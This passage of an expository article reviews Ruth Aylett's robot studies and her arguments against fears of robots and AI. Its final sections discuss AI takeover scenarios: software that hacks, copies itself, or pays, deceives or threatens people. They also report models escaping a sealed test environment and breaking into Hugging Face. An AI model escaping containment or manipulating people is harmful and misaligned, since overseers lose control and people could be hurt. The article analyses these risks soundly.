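Children liked the version of Susie with memory less and found its instructions harder to follow, although the team had expected memory to make her more likeable and empathic. With memory, her rating for being soft-hearted fell significantly, from 4.5 after the table session to 3.83 after the hunt, while the drop from 4.67 to 4.33 without memory was not significant. Hastie and colleagues suggest that Susie came across as a hard taskmaster who kept bringing up lessons while the children were trying to enjoy themselves.

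They also conclude that memory improved performance, but their analysis counted each route score twice, once for each of the two children who walked the route together. With each of the 18 pairs counted once, the published averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.13, which is not significant. The check on whether children noticed the memory also failed. Children who had the version with memory were less likely to agree that Susie remembered things about them, apparently because some were thinking of the robot indoors, which had known their names.

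Hastie and colleagues cite an experiment by Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme that gives the unwelcome findings some support. Children aged 7 and 8 learned more with a robot present, but lost the benefit when it behaved socially. The safest conclusion from EMOTE is that designers cannot assume a humanlike feature will help, even one as useful to human teachers as remembering the last lesson.

### A robot face for practising social signals

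EMOTE used software to try to read children's faces. In SoCoRo ("Socially Competent Robots"), which Aylett led, people read a robot's face instead. The project was intended for autistic adults who struggle to interpret signals from colleagues and managers, which can make it hard to find and keep a job. In behavioural skills training, a trainer explains and demonstrates a skill, lets the learner rehearse it and gives feedback. This is effective but takes a lot of staff time. The team hoped a robot could take over some of the work, perhaps by playing the boss in an office scene.

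The designers began by giving EMYS expressions of approval and disapproval. Its face has only 11 moving parts, so they could not copy human expressions directly. They matched its brows, eyelids and jaw to the facial movements that psychologists use to describe human faces. They then reviewed research on the levels of pleasure, arousal and dominance associated with each movement, and combined compatible movements into four expressions of each kind.

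McKenna, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Think I Approve of That?*, tested a robot's facial expressions on 77 visitors to the Glasgow Science Centre. The participants were not autistic, and their median age was nine. Each offered the robot four toy foods for breakfast, watched its face after each one, and put the food in a box marked "Like" or "Dislike".

| Intended meaning | Expression | Read as intended |
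|---|---|---|
| Approval | Upper eyelids raised, jaw dropped | 46 of 47 |
| Approval | Head up, jaw dropped | 45 of 51 |
| Approval | Outer brows raised, lips parted | 16 of 35 |
| Approval | Wink, head to the left | 8 of 51 |
| Disapproval | Chin raised, head down | 27 of 32 |
| Disapproval | Eyes closed, head down | 26 of 32 |
| Disapproval | Brows lowered, chin raised | 23 of 32 |
| Disapproval | Inner brows raised, lower lip down | 16 of 32 |

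Most visitors took the wink for disapproval. It lasted two seconds, which is slow for a wink, and the sideways movement of the head may have looked like the start of a "no". Overall, people read the robot correctly about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected from guessing. The paper reports higher figures for each age group because that analysis excludes the wink. McKenna and colleagues considered two of the expressions clear enough to use in later work, but both showed approval, and a robot boss would also need to show disapproval.

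A person's face is also harder to read than a robot that always shows what its program has computed, because people hide their feelings. In *An architecture for emotional facial expressions as social signals*, Aylett, Ritter and colleagues (2021) designed an extension of FAtiMA that would let an agent hide its emotions too. The agent appraises an event, and the resulting emotion goes to a simulated body, which begins to show it. The body also sends the emotion back to the agent as a new event, because the agent has to register that it is angry before it can suppress its anger. The agent can then judge whether showing the emotion is wise.

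In their example, a traveller walks into a bar and asks two customers the way to a hotel. They scowl and tell the traveller to wait for the barman. The traveller agent appraises this as a failure, becomes angry and starts to look it. A fast rule that angry faces provoke anger replaces the expression with a neutral one. A slower process then runs a copy of the agent's own appraisal system to predict how the customers would react, much as double appraisal does. It predicts that they would like the traveller less and be less helpful, so the agent decides to smile politely and wait.

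The team had not implemented the design. The results from Glasgow suggest that people might find it difficult to follow, since visitors misread several expressions that the robot held for three seconds, and a flash of anger would be much shorter. Aylett and her co-authors also ask whether it is right to build agents that can deceive people about their feelings. They answer that the line between lying and ordinary social tact is very blurred, and that an agent meant to be around for a long time will need some tact.

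The team also studied interruptions, another common difficulty at work. Autistic adults and a matched comparison group did a clerical task in a role-play while either a robot or a person interrupted them. The robot's interruptions disrupted the autistic adults marginally less than the person's did. This makes robots a plausible way to practise coping with interruptions, but the experiment did not test whether practice helps. *A Social Robot for Improving Interruptions Tolerance and Employability in Adults*, a later paper by researchers elsewhere, presents a robot designed for this problem.

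### Trust and pretence in dementia care

Deception is a more pressing concern when the user has dementia. AMPER is an animated character that supports reminiscence therapy, in which people recall and talk about their past, often using photographs or music. Older memories tend to survive longer than recent ones in Alzheimer's disease, so the conversation can build on what the person still remembers. Aylett worked on AMPER with colleagues including Mario Parra and Mei Yii Lim, who had designed much of LIREC's companion memory.

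Making a character trustworthy may make it more useful, but can also make it seem alive. In *Embodied Conversational Agents* (2023), Matthew Aylett, Lim and colleagues, including Ruth Aylett, ask whether designing a character for trust also means giving a false impression that it is sentient, and whether that deception could itself undermine trust. They argue that the usual measures of trust overlook the willing suspension of disbelief, through which a user can enjoy a character's company without being fooled, just as a theatre audience cares about a character while knowing that an actor is playing the part.

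The argument works well for someone who can step out of the fiction at any time. A person with advancing dementia may gradually lose that ability, so a pretence they accepted in the first month may have become a deception by the twelfth. One conversation about consent at the start would not be enough.

There is little evidence of benefit so far. dblp lists the 2024 demonstration and a case study on choosing the character's appearance, but no trial of whether talking to the character improves memory, mood or contact with relatives.

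### How much short studies can show

Three weeks was long by the standards of the field, and it exposed a problem with the charger that an hour in a laboratory would have missed. Nobody in the 50-person experiment had to live with the charger. Small, long studies are good at exposing such problems, because one serious fault in a real office is enough to justify a redesign, but they are much worse at establishing benefits. Five colleagues who agree to share a room with a robot cannot show how most people would feel about it, and the novelty may not wear off in three weeks. *Integrating Constrained Experiments in Long-Term Human–Robot Interaction* (Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2015) describes an eight-week study, but it had twelve participants, who met the robot in a house belonging to the University of Hertfordshire.

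Robots have since become easier to talk to. Heriot-Watt University's *Advancing human-robot interaction in social care settings* describes a robot called Basil that holds short conversations with residents and visitors at a housing development for older people in Stockton-on-Tees. Basil is a stationary head and shoulders, so it avoids Sarah's battery problem but cannot bring anyone a telephone. Unlike SoCoRo's recognition study, the project puts the robot among the people it is meant for. But it has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether Basil makes residents less lonely.

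## What has she told people who fear robots and AI?

Aylett gave her fullest answer in *Living with Robots: What Every Anxious Human Needs to Know* (MIT Press, 2021), a popular book she wrote with Patricia Vargas, who had worked with her on companion memory. Aylett's trials had shown how much can go wrong with a robot in an ordinary office, and she and Vargas use such facts in the book to answer the fear that robots will take over. Her literary agency, Graham Maw Christie, quotes her shorter answer to people who tell her that robots will take over the world, which is that they might, if they could do it "in about a couple of hours with no stairs".

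By 2021 she had been explaining robots to the public for about twenty years. Her first popular book, *Robots: Bringing Intelligent Machines to Life?* (2002), was for teenagers and gave each topic an illustrated two-page spread. In 2012 she performed at the Edinburgh Free Fringe with a robot poet called Sarah, and in 2016 one of her project's robots appeared in a live BBC broadcast. Her 2017 Fringe show was called *The Robots Are Coming*. That was also the working title of her book with Vargas, which The New Real still lists under that name. In 2011 she and Greg Michaelson edited a journal issue on the social impact of AI. She has also co-written papers on Experiential AI, an approach that uses art to make AI systems understandable.

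### The case in *Living with Robots*

Penguin Random House's web page for the book *Living with Robots* describes its aim as getting readers to see robots "as human-made artifacts rather than placeholders for our anxieties". Tarter reports in a podcast interview with Aylett, also titled *Living With Robots*, that she groups robots with cars, planes and washing machines as tools that people use.

Aylett told Tarter that humans are wired to treat anything that seems to act by itself as a social being, so they assume that a moving machine with a vaguely human shape has human abilities. Films encourage this mistake. She said that no film had ever used a real robot, only actors in costumes, then puppets, and now digital effects. *Living with Robots*, a review in an ethics journal (Arriagada Bruneau, 2021), describes how Aylett and Vargas's book traces the fear back through the "Frankenstein complex",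 the idea that a creation will turn on its maker. Aylett and Vargas connect this with people's habit of favouring their own group, which makes robots outsiders.

Aylett and Vargas compare imagined robots with real ones in *Why there won't be a robot uprising any time soon*, an article based on the book. They point out that a robot lawnmower needs a tape around the grass to stop it wandering off. Robot vacuum cleaners jam on Lego, and at least one has spread a puppy's mess across a house. Real robots fall downstairs, hit walls and run out of power after an hour or two. Most have wheels because walking on two legs is difficult and uses a lot of energy. Many robots that look independent have a human operator, so Aylett and Vargas advise anyone watching an impressive video to ask whether someone off camera is controlling the machine.

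In factories that use robot arms, each arm stays in one place and does a specialised job. Aylett and Vargas say that 90% of the cost of such a factory goes on making the surroundings predictable enough for the arms to work. They make a similar point about chess, where fixed rules limit what can happen. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose excellent moves but could not physically move the pieces.

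Aylett and Vargas argue that the intelligence of living creatures lies in coping with a messy world and depends on having a body and senses. A robot's camera produces a huge set of numbers, and working out what they show is like reading a billboard while seeing only separate coloured dots. Aylett and Vargas call this the difference between data and information. Navigation raises the same difficulty, because a robot in an unfamiliar building has to map the place and estimate its own position on the map from unreliable sensor readings. Movement also becomes harder as a robot becomes more flexible, because extra joints give it more ways to reach the same position and the software has to choose between them.

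The chapter on emotions is closest to Aylett's own research. According to Arriagada Bruneau, the book rejects both the view that robots should remain purely rational and the view that emotion should belong only to humans, because neither fits the way emotion and reason interact in people. Aylett and Vargas say that machines can model emotions but cannot feel them. This is consistent with the systems Aylett built, in which fear was a number that influenced what a character did next.

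They conclude that robots are useful in narrow roles. PARO, a furry robot seal for people with dementia, wriggles when someone strokes it and turns towards familiar voices, and they say clinical studies have found benefits. A walking frame could become a robot that guides its owner around the house and reminds them to drink. Exoskeletons, powered frames worn on the body, can help people repeat exercises after a stroke.

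For the same reason, they worry about what people do with robots. They call automated lethal weapons "a definite threat", such as drones that decide who is a terrorist and then kill them. They oppose replacing human carers with robots, because machines cannot care. Organisations can also hide behind automated decisions by saying "the computer said No". The book also discusses sex robots as an ethical problem. The Publishers Weekly trade review *Living with Robots* (2021) quotes the book's question about why higher productivity has brought more inequality and casual work instead of a four-day week.

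If someone arms a drone and lets it choose targets, its poor judgment makes it dangerous. Showing that machines have limited abilities therefore answers the fear of a robot uprising, but it doesn't show that the machines are safe.

### What reviewers praised and criticised

Reviewers generally liked the book. Publishers Weekly found it well researched and nuanced, but said "textbookish" explanations slowed it in places. Hedgecock praised its clarity in the *Morning Star* review *What about the weapons?* but wanted diagrams for the passage on emergence.

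Hedgecock's more serious objection was that the reassurance depends on looking only at the very near future. He contrasts the book with the views of Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who was so alarmed by the field's pace that he called for international regulation of lethal autonomous weapons. Aylett and Vargas also worry about such weapons, so the disagreement is mainly about how far ahead to look. Hedgecock also quotes several of their forecasts, which can now be compared with what happened. They wrote that handling objects in general was "not anywhere near feasible today", that speech and language abilities would be limited "for the foreseeable future", and that researchers "do not currently have any idea" how to give a robot artificial general intelligence (the ability to deal with the full range of problems that people can).

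Arriagada Bruneau called the book an excellent introduction but thought the last chapter, on ethics, lacked depth. Aylett and Vargas write there that "People have morals; and machines do not", and argue that giving robots rights or morals would shift responsibility away from their makers. Arriagada Bruneau objected that they never explain why a machine could not have morals. The objection is fair, because their concern about responsibility is a good reason to hold manufacturers to account but does not settle whether a machine could ever be a moral agent.

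She also wanted more on the singularity, the idea that machines will improve until they far exceed human intelligence. The book criticises the idea briefly in its chapter on touch and handling, then moves on to artificial limbs. This is an important gap in a book for anxious readers, since some of them fear a machine that could outthink people, even if its physical abilities were limited.

### Six myths about AI

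A later essay dealt with AI more broadly. Aylett wrote it with Vassilis Galanos, SJ Bennett and Drew Hemment, and its claims belong to all four. Galanos, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *AI Myths Debunked*, reject six beliefs:

1. AI learns like humans. They reply that it finds statistical associations without understanding meaning or cause. Face analysis trained on too few people of colour, for example, works badly on dark skin.
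2. AI will take our jobs. They think people overestimate AI and underestimate the judgment that many jobs require. Past inventions destroyed some jobs and created others, and they consider low pay and insecurity political problems as well as technical ones.
3. AI is immaterial. It needs data centres, cables, minerals, water and a great deal of electricity.
4. AI is a person. They describe AI as a set of algorithms, or lists of steps like a recipe, and say that people readily empathise with anything that seems similar to them.
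5. AI is capable of autonomous actions. Many robot videos are staged, and some show the one successful run in a hundred. The programs are specialised and fail in new contexts.
6. AI will outsmart humans. A faster computer with more memory processes the same data sooner, they say, but this does not make it cleverer. Robots also depend on batteries that last a few hours.

Galanos and colleagues revised the essay after publishing a version that did not mention ChatGPT or other generative AI, and the changes show where they thought the argument needed work. They added the myth that AI is immaterial, though the introduction still refers to five myths. They also added a warning that text generators invent academic references, and widened the claim that people underestimate the judgment needed in many "manual jobs" to cover "manual or cognitive jobs".

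They left the passage about outsmarting humans unchanged. That is a weakness, because AI learned to hold a conversation after developers changed the design of the models and trained them on far more text, not only through faster processing of the same data. Someone worried about superintelligence in 2024 would have had those changes in mind, but the essay answers a cruder argument about processor speed. The point about batteries is even weaker, since ChatGPT runs in a data centre connected to the electricity grid.

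### Which claims depend on having a body?

An AI takeover would not require robots. A program could break into computers, copy itself, or persuade and pay people to act for it. The table sorts the main claims in the book and the essay by whether they would apply to such a program.

| Claim | Does it apply to software without a body? |
|---|---|
| Batteries run out, and robots fall or cannot climb stairs | No |
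| Handling unfamiliar objects is very hard | Only when the software needs physical work done |
| Turning sensor readings into useful information is hard | Much less, because text and code are already symbols |
| Programs fail outside familiar settings | Yes |
| Machines do not understand language | Yes |
| Faster computers are not cleverer | Yes |
| People make and control the machines | Yes |

Aylett's Virtual Teletubbies had an advantage over robots because they had ready-made descriptions of objects. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks over many steps) has the same advantage when it works with files and web pages.

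Aylett and Vargas's forecast about language has proved the least accurate. They wrote that speech systems "run out of steam" beyond question and answer, but language models now hold long, open-ended conversations and write working software. One can still argue that these models do not understand what they write, but that matters much less for whether they could do harm than for whether anyone should regard them as people.

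The book also argues that connecting robots to the internet would not make them more dangerous by letting them pursue larger goals. According to Arriagada Bruneau, it reasons that data is not the same as usable information and that robots are bad at revising their plans. This is one of the few places where Aylett and Vargas deal directly with a danger that does not depend on a physical body, and recent events count against their argument. Riemer and Peter (2026) report in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a sealed environment during an internal cyber security test, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

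The test concerned cyber security, so hacking was presumably part of the task, and the incident was far from a takeover. But the incident is strong evidence against the claim that programs fail as soon as they leave a familiar setting. It also weakens the reassurance that people control what they make, since OpenAI had built the environment to contain the models.

Riemer and Peter reject the idea that the singularity has arrived because AI cannot yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter (University of Sydney, *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?*, 2026). Even if they are right, the models that broke into Hugging Face needed neither ability. Developers can also use one model to help build the next, so AI could help improve AI without any single model retraining itself.

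Some prominent researchers take the danger of a takeover seriously. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long argued that the risk is substantial. One of his concerns is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern neural networks, has warned publicly since 2023 that superintelligence may be closer than he once expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

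Their argument does not require a machine to have feelings, consciousness or a human way of learning, so the danger would remain even if Aylett were right about all three. Her lawnmower has no wish to escape, but it still leaves the lawn if nobody lays the tape. An AI system that pursues a high score might likewise cross a boundary without resenting its makers, and it could do far more damage. This does not show how likely a takeover is, which depends on how quickly AI abilities grow and whether safeguards keep up.

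### Robots in 2026

Some of the claims about bodies have held up better than others. Running on two legs is no longer a good example of something robots cannot do. *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (Fung, 2026) reports that a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. Usain Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds. *I robot battono i record ma non piegano i panni* (Glickman, 2026) describes another robot that cleared three metres in the high jump and a third that played table tennis against an Olympic champion.

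Handling objects is still a good example of what robots do poorly. Glickman reports that the games also showed how far humanoid robots are from practical work. The article quotes the computer scientist Karen Liu, who says most people wrongly expect a backflip to be harder for a robot than folding laundry. AsiaOne's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) called packaging, warehouse work and connecting cables the real test. Aylett and Vargas had similarly observed that cleaners' work takes more skill than people often assume. A running track is fairly predictable, so a sprint record does not refute their claim that robots struggle in messy surroundings.

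### How could she reply?

Aylett does not seem to have said anything publicly in 2025 or 2026 about whether AI could threaten humanity's survival. Holyrood lists the ethics of AI systems in public settings among her recent interests but does not give her view on the survival question. The reply below is one she could make based on her earlier work, but she has not made it herself.

She could start from the essay's third myth. Software runs on physical equipment, and people generate the electricity, replace failed parts and connect the cables. An AI system that got rid of people would soon stop working unless robots could do those jobs. In 2026, plugging in a cable was still a task used to test robots. The limits on robot bodies would still matter, because they would also limit what software could do without human help.

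This is a good argument against a sudden takeover that leaves no role for people, but a much weaker one against a takeover that keeps them working. A system could pay, deceive or threaten the technicians it needed, and people's readiness to treat machines as social beings, which Aylett emphasises, might make them easier to manipulate. An attack on hospitals or power stations could also kill many people even if the system that launched it shut down a week later. The protection would also shrink as robots improved, and their improvement at running took only about five years.

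She might also say that talk of rogue machines lets companies avoid blame. People at OpenAI chose to train the two models, set the test and designed the environment that failed to contain them. This fits her long-held view that machines are artefacts and their makers are responsible for them. Christiano and Hinton could accept all of this, because a company can be fully responsible for a system it does not know how to control.
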